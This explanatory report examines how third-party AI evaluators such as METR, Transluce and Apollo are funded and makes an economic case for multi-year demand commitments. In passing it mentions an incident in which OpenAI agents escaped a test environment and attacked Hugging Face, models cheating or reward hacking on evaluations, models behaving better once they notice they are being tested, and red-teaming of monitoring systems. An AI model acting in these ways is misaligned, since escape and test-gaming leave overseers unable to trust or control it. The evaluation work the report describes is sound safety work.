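# Multi-Year Demand Commitments for Third-Party AI Evaluators

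## Who evaluates AI models from outside, and who pays them

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI models or checks how their developers manage the risks. Developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most advanced models. They run many tests themselves, but outside evaluators bring methods and specialist knowledge that a developer may lack, and have less reason to hope for a particular result. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators, put the number of evaluators at a few dozen worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

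Third-party AI evaluators rely on gifts, free use of models, short contracts and investors' money, and much of this support can stop at fairly short notice. One remedy might be a demand commitment, a binding advance promise to buy a stated amount of an evaluator's work on stated terms. Governments and foundations have made similar promises to suppliers of vaccines and space transport. Whether such promises would work for AI evaluation depends a good deal on what evaluators do and who pays for it now.

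### One engagement, from access to report

An engagement is one agreed piece of work, with a scope, a period and a report, and it starts with a negotiation over access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one in unusual detail. In November 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to send staff into OpenAI for six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (a model earning a good score in a way its trainers did not intend).

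OpenAI must approve each member of the team. The team gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It also gets transcripts of earlier training and test runs. Transluce can ask for more during the work, and will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

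The evaluator then tests the model, in the simplest case by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing the responses. Newer models use tools and work through long tasks, so the result also depends on the "harness", the software that gives the model tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI has written that this setup can change key aspects of a system's performance, and that a useful report therefore states which claim the test was designed to examine. A low score might be due to a weak model or a poorly built harness, and finding out which takes skilled people and a lot of computing.

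The developer usually reads the report before anyone else. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce keeps editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a complete version.

Other evaluators work under different terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints contract excerpts that require an assessor to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators on the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and may publish without approval, and those on the top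 tier have nearly the access of an employee.

Six weeks is also a long time by the field's standards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope and ended up with four days, NPR found in the nonprofit's disclosure. SecureBio made that disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for evaluators. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

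### Evaluations, red-teaming and audits

People use "evaluation" loosely for several jobs that need different access and staff. In the strict sense, a model evaluation measures what a model can do, or what it tends to do when left to itself. SecureBio's biology tests are an example.

Red-teaming means attacking a safeguard to show its developer where it fails. In March 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit, published the results of red-teaming the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

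An audit of practices checks whether a company does what its safety policy promises and whether its evidence supports its conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close to this. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a lot of other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A test score alone would not have produced the second finding, because that finding depends on how the company interpreted its own evidence.

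Sometimes outside groups review a developer's tests rather than run their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method instead, and changed the procedure in response.

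Full audits seem to be the rarest kind of outside evaluation. None of the four outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi complained in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Four kinds of organisation

The best-known evaluators, including METR and Transluce, are nonprofits. METR focuses on how much a model can do without human help and whether AI could speed up AI research. Apollo Research does similar work but focuses more narrowly on whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. It resembles a research group, though its website also promotes a product, Watcher.

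Vals AI is a for-profit startup that builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to measure how models perform in particular industries. CNBC (2026) reported that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors are presumably attracted partly because industry benchmarks interest businesses that buy AI, as well as people who worry about it.

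Consultancies have entered the field more recently. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, has staff who can test safeguards and the backing of a very large company, which no nonprofit in the field has.

Governments also run evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which work with OpenAI. These bodies are publicly funded, so they don't depend on winning engagements the way other evaluators do. The greater risk for them is a change in political priorities.

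### Where the money comes from

Philanthropy pays for salaries and for research that no customer has ordered. METR says in *Why donate?* that independent funding is crucial to its ability to pursue the most promising research directions. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at the conference organiser TED, committed about $38 million to Canary, a joint project of METR and the policy research institute RAND. The money was for building tests of dangerous capabilities and, according to RAND (2024), for running them on each new generation of advanced models before release. METR's share was about $17 million (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

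But when a grant runs out, the donor decides whether to give another. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, has received repeated grants from the funder Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $8.5 million in April 2025 and about $22.7 million in October 2026, with smaller grants in between. Coefficient Giving still decided on each grant separately.

Developers pay evaluators by the job, which can last days or a few months. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors. Some of this compensation comes as credits for using OpenAI's models. The company also wrote that some assessors decline compensation on principle and that no payment depends on the result.

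Credits and free access should count as income, even for evaluators who refuse cash. Developers charge for their models by the token, a small chunk of text, and serious testing uses an enormous number of tokens. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing and supplies devices and desks. This kind of support doesn't cover wages, and it usually ends with the engagement, although METR's founder mentioned in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that several labs also gave METR ongoing free access for research.

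METR has so far earned only a small part of its income from government contracts, by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of humans losing control of AI. Vals AI has money from investors, which pays for growth ahead of revenue. This funding has no end date, but investors want a return, so customers eventually have to buy the product.

### METR's finances

METR merits close examination because developers and journalists turn to it first and because it has taken the strictest position on payment of any evaluator. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022. It grew out of the evaluation team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

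METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, which include tests of new models, reviews of developers' risk reports and investigations of incidents. It has not taken any other funding from AI companies either, and it now also declines donations from employees of the leading developers. Barnes wrote in her earlier post that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

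The one large gap in the rule is that METR uses a significant quantity of free tokens from the companies it assesses. METR has disclosed that these tokens, together with its access to unreleased models, give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with those companies.

METR refuses fees but is still well funded. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, CNBC reported, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures are not fully comparable, because donors may pay out commitments over several years, while the 2024 figure comes from a tax filing that covers a single year. Even so, the increase is very large for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff, and the new commitments amount to more than $1.4 million per employee.

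That ratio suggests that METR was not short of cash in late 2026, but Barnes told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers. The strain showed in its best-known project that year, an investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and one outside colleague did the work without pay, over a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

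### The pledges of September 2026

The Hugging Face attack also changed what developers were willing to promise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged the same. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It commits the signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, but does not specify who should pay the evaluator or how much access the evaluator should have.

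Anthropic went further than OpenAI in the weeks that followed. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of its own risk assessment teams. It also gave up the right to block what they publish, though it can still ask them to remove a few narrow kinds of information, such as customer data. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Critics called it a retreat. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

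Even limited embedded evaluations require many staff. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The six METR employees at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI. An evaluator can fit a few days of testing before each release around its grant-funded work, but keeping teams at several developers all year requires continuous funding.

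Nobody had settled who should pay outside evaluators of AI models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, for example by holding none of its shares and taking none of its funding. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and justifies this by the urgency of the job. The company wrote on its blog that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources". No such pool existed at the time, and METR and the other nonprofits in talks with Anthropic were planning to pay for their part of the experiment themselves.

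## Evaluator capacity and why it is hard to sustain

Evaluator capacity is the ability to do competent evaluations when they are needed. It depends on specialist staff, tests that are still hard enough for the newest models, computing power, good security and access to the models. An evaluator needs all of these at once, since even a large, experienced team can do little with a model it can't access.

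The number of reports an evaluator publishes is a poor guide to its capacity. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 exercise in which government AI institutes from several countries tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and received credit as co-authors of the report. But Singapore and the UK led the testing, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running any models, so it is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. Adan and colleagues argue that an evaluator must be able to run tests, repeat them and continue testing over time, and that freedom to publish doesn't guarantee any of these abilities.

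Reports also differ greatly in how much work they take. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data for a single review. In a tally of reports, that review would count the same as SecureBio's report from four days with OpenAI's Astra model.

### What an evaluator has to maintain

Staff are probably the largest cost. Business Standard reported that METR's job postings offered salaries of up to $503,000. Machine learning skills are often not enough. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that even a simple set of questions can require an expert in virology, and that some tests of weapons risks require people with security clearances.

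The tests themselves go out of date. METR is best known for measuring a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. METR released an enlarged set in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for the winter already described that set as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR could not put a useful upper limit on what the model can do because it had too few tasks that the model fails.

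Harder tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described one case in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. EquiStamp had a request for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

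Computing for standard tests is fairly cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 in fees to run one agent through eight benchmarks, so a hundred such runs would cost much less than one senior researcher. Careful evaluators would spend more, because they repeat their tests and most of those benchmarks record only one attempt at each task. Long tasks also cost more. In *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over one software benchmark cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

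Evaluators hold developers' secrets, so they also need to guard against theft. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and attackers later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR investigated both incidents with outside security consultants and believes no sensitive information leaked (METR, 2026).

Access is the one part of capacity that an evaluator can't buy in advance and store. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the funding lasts, but a developer's free credits as only partly under its control, because the developer can withdraw them.

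Many of these costs continue between engagements, because the evaluator still has to pay its permanent staff, replace old tests and maintain its security. Only spending on test-specific computing, travel and temporary contractors stops when an engagement ends. Some of the most useful work also happens between engagements. In spring 2026 METR released Hawk, its software for running very large evaluations, and at least one government unit now uses it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that period adds that METR moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. This probably made METR more capable, but it also turned a cost it could cut quickly into a permanent one.

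### Why the income is unreliable

Developers tend to want outside tests just before they release a model, so the work comes in bunches. METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. Its list of updates shows four assessments of developers between that day and 5 November, and none in the nearly three months before. METR was busy that summer investigating the Hugging Face attack, but nobody could have planned for that work either.

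The work would spread out more evenly if developers invited evaluators in at regular intervals. METR favours this for safety reasons and considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of single models at public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, has argued that a smart, misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal testing.

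Evaluators also have very few possible buyers. METR's first industry-wide risk report, in May 2026, covered the internal models of only four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Harmony Intelligence, an evaluator with four research engineers, had worked with two AI labs, one government and one grantmaker by the end of its first year, its chief executive said in the talk *Third-Party Evals*. A firm with four clients could lose a quarter of them because one official changed jobs. The chief executive also said that labs had little reason to prioritise evaluations because they were still voluntary.

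AI developers largely determine what evaluators must pay their staff, because they hire people with similar skills and can pay them far more than a nonprofit can. If OpenAI and Anthropic raise their salaries, evaluators must raise theirs or lose people, even in a year when the evaluators have less work.

Finally, most of the benefit of a good evaluation goes to people who don't pay for it. If an evaluator discovers that a model could help someone build a bioweapon, everyone is safer once the developer fixes the problem. The developer benefits too, but it also faces delay and bad publicity, so it will tend to order less testing than the public would want. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the related argument that market rates for elite evaluators may be lower than the value of their work to society, which is one reason to fund evaluation publicly, like official measurement standards.

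Businesses that use AI could become another source of income, but early sales were weak. In 2025 The Information obtained revenue data from several startups that sell evaluation software. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for building AI models, had annual recurring revenue of $50 million, but only 2%, about $1 million, came from its evaluation product, Weave. These data are old for such a fast-moving market, and Vals AI's growth in 2026 suggests that demand has picked up. Still, testing whether a bank's chatbot invents facts is quite different from studying whether a model might escape human control.

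### An invented evaluator

A simple example shows how much uneven demand can harm an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator has fixed costs of $16 million a year. This is about the scale METR planned for 2026, when it was seeking roughly $5 million for each of its three main areas of work (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). Each engagement brings in $2.5 million and costs $0.5 million to carry out, leaving $2 million towards the fixed costs, so the evaluator breaks even at eight engagements a year.

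The $2.5 million price is a guess. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate each contract separately and keep it confidential (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026), so there is no public price list to check it against.

Now suppose that demand can be 4, 8 or 12 engagements a year, that the same staff can handle all 12, and that buyers may promise to order at least 6.

| Engagements demanded | Result without a guarantee | Result with a guaranteed floor of six |
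|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8 million loss | $4 million loss |
| 8 | Break-even | Break-even |
| 12 | $8 million surplus | $8 million surplus |

In the low year, the guarantee makes buyers order two engagements they would otherwise have skipped. They pay $5 million for these, and the evaluator spends $1 million carrying them out, so its loss falls by $4 million. It still loses money because six engagements are fewer than the eight it needs.

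The difference matters more when low years are consecutive. Two in a row would cost the evaluator $16 million without a guarantee, equal to a full year of fixed costs, but $8 million with the floor. An evaluator that saves only from its own surpluses would need two excellent years to build a reserve for the larger loss but only one for the smaller.

If the evaluator has no reserves, it has to cut costs. Four engagements contribute only $8 million, so it would have to halve its fixed costs to break even. Since most of those costs are wages, this would mean laying off roughly half the team. If demand rose to twelve engagements the following year, the evaluator could not do the work, and the people it had laid off might well be working for the developers by then.

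The guarantee also raises the evaluator's average profit, from zero to about $1.3 million a year if the three levels of demand are equally likely. Buyers could reasonably ask for a somewhat lower price in return.

All of this assumes that the buyers keep their promise, and even then the evaluator needs some reserves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that, for evaluators that a public authority designates, the law require both payment in advance and sufficient reserves.

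### Is money the main limit?

The example treats money as the problem, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, partly agrees. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," he said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In the same article, Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania called the field "not robust enough right now", and CNBC gave METR's small staff as an example.

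But METR is an odd example of an evaluator short of money, and Barnes has attributed its hiring trouble to a lack of talent. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks even the six METR researchers at Anthropic are far too few. He predicted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that keeping up with the company's internal documents would take up most of their capacity.

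However, money and talent are hard to separate. Barnes also wrote in a post that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, because AI companies' pay was rising so quickly. METR later credited donors and strong interest from candidates for its spring 2026 hires. More money evidently helps hire some researchers, but each additional one may be harder to find.

A demand commitment could help evaluators hire over several years, because guaranteed work lets them offer permanent jobs and train less experienced people. NTIA, a technology policy agency in the US Commerce Department, similarly suggested in a report on AI accountability that market demand could show students that checking AI systems is a viable career. But a commitment can't produce experienced researchers quickly. If buyers gave guarantees to several evaluators at once, the evaluators might mostly bid up the pay of the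 same few people. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further, because many qualified people work for developers.

Access seems to be a more serious limit for tests before release. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that developers give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence leads to the short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks.

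Anthropic shared internal test scores with METR, including those of three unreleased models, and let METR interview the people building them. After 11 weeks of work on Anthropic's data, METR concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR could hardly have worked this out with access only to public models, however large its budget. But Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to take a lot on trust.

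Whether a demand commitment improves access depends on who makes it. A developer that promises to buy six engagements can also promise each evaluator a minimum number of weeks and its own connection, whereas a foundation can promise only money. If the developers then refuse access, the evaluator can't do the work and receives nothing from a guarantee that covers only completed engagements.

Perhaps nobody yet knows how to evaluate AI well. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported that in July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming (whether a model secretly works against its users or developers). The institute found that many relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. A year later Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people still hadn't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI,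 and that results become less reliable as researchers move from single models to groups of agents.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a good test of this view because access was not the obvious obstacle. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. Yet the time horizon METR (2026) measured depended heavily on how it detected and counted the model's cheating. More staff might have caught more cheating, but they would still have had to decide how to score it.

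Models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and behave better as a result. METR has considered building very realistic simulations to get around this, but said in its winter progress report that it was unclear whether building them would be feasible.

A demand commitment could fund research on such problems if the price of each engagement covered time for it or the buyer paid for it separately. A promise to buy a certain number of standard tests could discourage that research, because the evaluator would earn more by repeating old methods than by developing new ones. METR's enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated within a few months, so a buyer who named the tests at the start of a five-year contract would probably spend most of the money on tests that no longer revealed much.

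## What counts as a demand commitment

A demand commitment is a binding advance promise to buy an evaluator's work or availability. It must specify the buyer, what they will buy, the price, the duration, and what happens if they withdraw. An arrangement that leaves one of these open can still be useful, but an evaluator would be taking a risk if it relied on that arrangement to hire people.

### The five features

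A demand commitment has to come from a buyer the evaluator could take to court, such as a company, a foundation or a ministry, and not from the AI industry as a whole, which can't sign a contract. A commitment to one named supplier is called a volume guarantee, and a commitment to any supplier whose product meets a published specification is called an advance market commitment.

The contract should carefully define what the buyer will buy, because evaluations vary so much in size. A developer that had promised "six evaluations a year" could keep its word with six jobs as short as SecureBio's four days with Astra. Weeks of staff time would be a better unit. The contract should also specify access, because an evaluator, unlike a vaccine maker, can't start work until its customer gives it access to the models.

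The price can be a fixed sum or a formula. A fixed sum is risky over five years for an evaluator whose wages follow those at OpenAI and Anthropic. If pay rose by 15% a year, the wage bill would double in five years, and an initially profitable contract could start losing money well before it ended. A formula tied to researchers' pay would avoid this, although the two sides would have to agree how to measure that pay.

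A commitment should last about as long as whatever the evaluator pays for up front stays useful. A newly trained researcher may be useful for many years, but a set of tests can become outdated in months, so it makes sense for a buyer to commit to a team for longer than to any particular test.

Finally, the contract has to specify what the buyer owes if it withdraws. If either side can end a five-year contract with 30 days' notice, the evaluator can count on only 30 days of revenue when it hires staff.

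### Grants, investments, frameworks and pledges

A grant pays an organisation to attempt something, and the donor usually has no claim to a particular number of finished evaluations. A multi-year grant may be safer for an evaluator's payroll than a demand commitment, because the donor keeps paying even if developers refuse access. However, the donor has to guess in advance who will do good work.

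*Strong Medicine* (2004), a book on vaccines for poor countries by the economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster, distinguishes "push" funding, which pays for research effort, from "pull" funding, which promises to buy a working vaccine. It describes how the US Agency for International Development spent more than $60 million of push funding on malaria vaccine research in the 1980s, and predicted in 1984 that a vaccine would be ready within about five years. Prosecutors later brought criminal charges against several of the people involved. The research produced no vaccine, so pull funding would have cost the agency nothing.

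An equity investor pays for a share of a company and its future profits. Putting $40 million into Vals AI did not commit its investors to buying any benchmarks. Ownership also brings control, whereas a customer that only buys evaluations doesn't acquire the evaluator. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

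A framework contract sets the terms on which a buyer may place orders, often without obliging it to place any. This can save a lot of negotiation. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. If a developer and an evaluator settled such questions once, their next engagement could start much sooner. But a framework without orders gives the evaluator no money to pay salaries.

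A framework can contain a small demand commitment. For example, US federal rules for "indefinite-quantity" contracts require the agency to order a stated minimum, which must be more than a token amount. An evaluator offered a framework should therefore check the minimum before the maximum.

A public pledge is the weakest of these arrangements because no specific party can enforce it. Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access is an example. Boise State Public Radio reported that, under the terms OpenAI announced two months later, Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

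Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised the access, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The auditors probably had to negotiate because Altman's pledge didn't name any evaluators or set any terms, which left each evaluator to bargain for them from the beginning.

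Still, pledges have some effect. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors and said the work supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### The hold-up problem

The economic case for a binding promise is based on the hold-up problem. A supplier has to spend money before it can sell anything. Once it has spent the money, it can't get it back, so it will accept any price that covers its running costs. The supplier expects the buyer to take advantage of this by offering a low price, so it doesn't invest, even when both sides would have gained from the deal.

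Suppose an evaluator must spend $8 million to hire a team and build tests for one developer's internal systems. Each assessment then costs $0.5 million and is worth $2 million to the developer, which needs ten of them over five years. The ten assessments are worth $20 million and cost $13 million, including the initial outlay, so the project is worth doing.

But once the evaluator has spent its $8 million, the developer can offer $0.6 million per assessment. The evaluator should accept, because that is still more than the $0.5 million each one costs to run. It then recovers only $1 million of the $8 million it spent.

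| Arrangement | Price per assessment | Number ordered | Evaluator's result | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract; developer dictates the price | $0.6 million | 10 | $7 million loss | $14 million |
| No contract; the two split the gain equally | $1.25 million | 10 | $0.5 million loss | $7.5 million |
| Contract fixes only the price; demand falls | $1.4 million | 3 | $5.3 million loss | $1.8 million |
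| Contract fixes price and number | $1.4 million | 10 | $1 million profit | $6 million |

Without a contract, the developer would not get the large gains from low prices, because an evaluator that expected those prices would not have built the team. In practice, the developer does best by committing to a contract in advance.

The evaluator loses $0.5 million even when the two sides bargain as equals. Let *k* be the initial outlay, *n* the number of assessments, *v* the value of each to the buyer and *c* the cost of carrying one out. The project is worthwhile if *n*(*v* − *c*) is larger than *k*, but an evaluator that can bargain for only a share *s* of the gain will invest only if *s* × *n*(*v* − *c*) is larger than *k*. In the example, *n*(*v* − *c*) is $15 million, and half of that is $7.5 million, which is $0.5 million less than the $8 million outlay. Without a contract, the evaluator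 would therefore turn down every project with an outlay between $7.5 million and $15 million.

The contract has to fix both the price and the number of assessments. If it fixes only the price, the developer may order three instead of ten, but the evaluator needs nine to recover its outlay. If it leaves the price to be settled later, the developer can go back to offering $0.6 million.

The cancellation fee matters just as much. If the developer could leave the contract for $1 million, it could wait until the evaluator had built its team, pay the fee, and then offer $0.6 million for each assessment. It would pay $7 million in total, half of the $14 million it had promised. With a fee of $8 million, doing this would cost the developer exactly $14 million, so it would have nothing to gain. The fee could fall over time. After five assessments at the full price, the evaluator would have recovered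 $4.5 million, and a fee of $3.5 million would cover the rest.

Kremer and Glennerster apply this reasoning to vaccines for diseases such as malaria. Developing a vaccine is very expensive, but making another dose can be cheap. Once a vaccine exists, governments and aid agencies want to pay as little as possible for it, often because a lower price lets them vaccinate more children. Drug companies know this, so they put their research money elsewhere.

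Kremer and Glennerster's remedy is a legally binding promise, made before the vaccine exists, to buy a certain number of doses at a price high enough to repay the cost of the research. An independent committee would decide whether a vaccine met the specification. The countries that receive the vaccine would also contribute some money, as a check that they actually want it. In return for the high price on the early doses, the manufacturer would agree to sell later ones cheaply.

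Hold-up is less of a worry when the evaluator has other customers. If other developers paid for $5 million of its team and tests, only $3 million would depend on this one buyer, and the evaluator's half of the gain would more than cover that. Reputation also helps, since a developer that forced down one evaluator's price after it had invested would have trouble finding another. But there are only a handful of developers to sell to, so an evaluator can't rely heavily on other customers or on reputation.

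The theory also seems to fit evaluators that refuse payment. METR charges nothing for its risk assessments, so a developer can't push for a lower price, but it can reduce METR's access after METR has set staff aside for the job. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, as quoted by thezvi, that METR's first assessment has a narrower scope than METR had proposed. That could be hold-up or ordinary caution about secrets. Either way, METR can't easily take the same team elsewhere, because no other company can let it study OpenAI's largest training run.

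### Products that exist and products nobody has invented

Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder worked out the formal theory of advance market commitments in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020). In their model, a donor bargains with a vaccine maker after the maker has sunk its investment. They find that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to being ready.

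When a product is still a long way off, the buyer wants to encourage research. It doesn't know which company will succeed, so it should promise to buy from any company that meets the specification. It also has to offer enough to compensate for the risk of failure. A company that spends $100 million on a project with a one-in-ten chance of success needs to earn about $1 billion above its production costs if it succeeds to break even on average.

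When a product is nearly ready, the main worry is whether the supplier will build enough capacity. This was the case with the pneumococcal vaccine, for which donors made the first large commitment of this kind. Paying a bonus per dose until a fund runs out works poorly for such products. Say the fund holds $100 million and pays $10 a dose. A factory that makes ten million doses a year empties the fund in one year, while a factory a tenth of the size takes ten years but collects the same $100 million. The manufacturer loses some interest by waiting, but may save more by building the smaller factory. Meanwhile, most of the children go without the vaccine for years. The buyer can prevent this by tying the money to the capacity the supplier promises to install.

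AI evaluation lies somewhere between these cases. Evaluators already know how to test a model's knowledge of biology, attack a developer's monitoring system or review a risk report, but few people can do this work, and access to the models is scarce. A buyer should therefore pay for capacity, such as a team of a set size that is available for a set number of weeks each year. If the buyer only paid a fixed total for a fixed number of reports, an evaluator could keep its team small and deliver the reports late, after the models were obsolete.

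Other parts of evaluation are closer to the malaria vaccine. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a capable model is behaving well only because it has noticed the test. A buyer could make an open commitment to buy such a method from whoever invented it, but would have to specify what counts as a working method. Vaccine trials can compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but an evaluator who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is honest or the test missed its deception.

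A buyer could set a clear standard of success by training models with hidden faults and paying any evaluator whose method finds them. But evaluators might become good at finding the kinds of faults the buyer thought to plant, while faults that arise by accident in training could look quite different.

So a single contract probably shouldn't cover both established tests and new methods. For established tests, a volume guarantee to a few named evaluators seems suitable, with freedom to replace the tests as models improve. Grants are a better fit for new methods, as is an open prize if someone can write a convincing specification. Many projects will fall in between, because evaluators often have to invent part of the method during the engagement.

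### The Anthropic–Accenture agreement

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) includes the largest sum anyone has attached to outside evaluation. It states that the two companies "each expect to invest at least $1 billion" in building evaluation capacity over the next five years. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, which includes evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and testing safeguards.

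Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the arrangement is not exclusive, and that Anthropic will use other evaluators and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. The companies also said that Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access, so that they can observe models during training and talk to staff.

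The public terms lack most of the five features of a demand commitment, though they look like one because they specify a buyer, a supplier, a large sum and a five-year period.

It is unclear whether either company has bound itself to anything. American listed companies routinely use "expect" for forecasts, including plans they may not carry out, and securities law gives them some protection when those forecasts are wrong. A private contract may contain firmer promises, but other evaluators and the public can't count on promises they haven't seen.

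The public terms also don't specify how much work Anthropic will buy, since they list types of work but no number of assessments, staff or weeks. Accenture's billion is the supplier's own spending, which Accenture presumably hopes to recover from customers, so it is not demand. Only Anthropic's billion could be a purchase, and it might include spending on Anthropic's own staff, secure offices and computing power.

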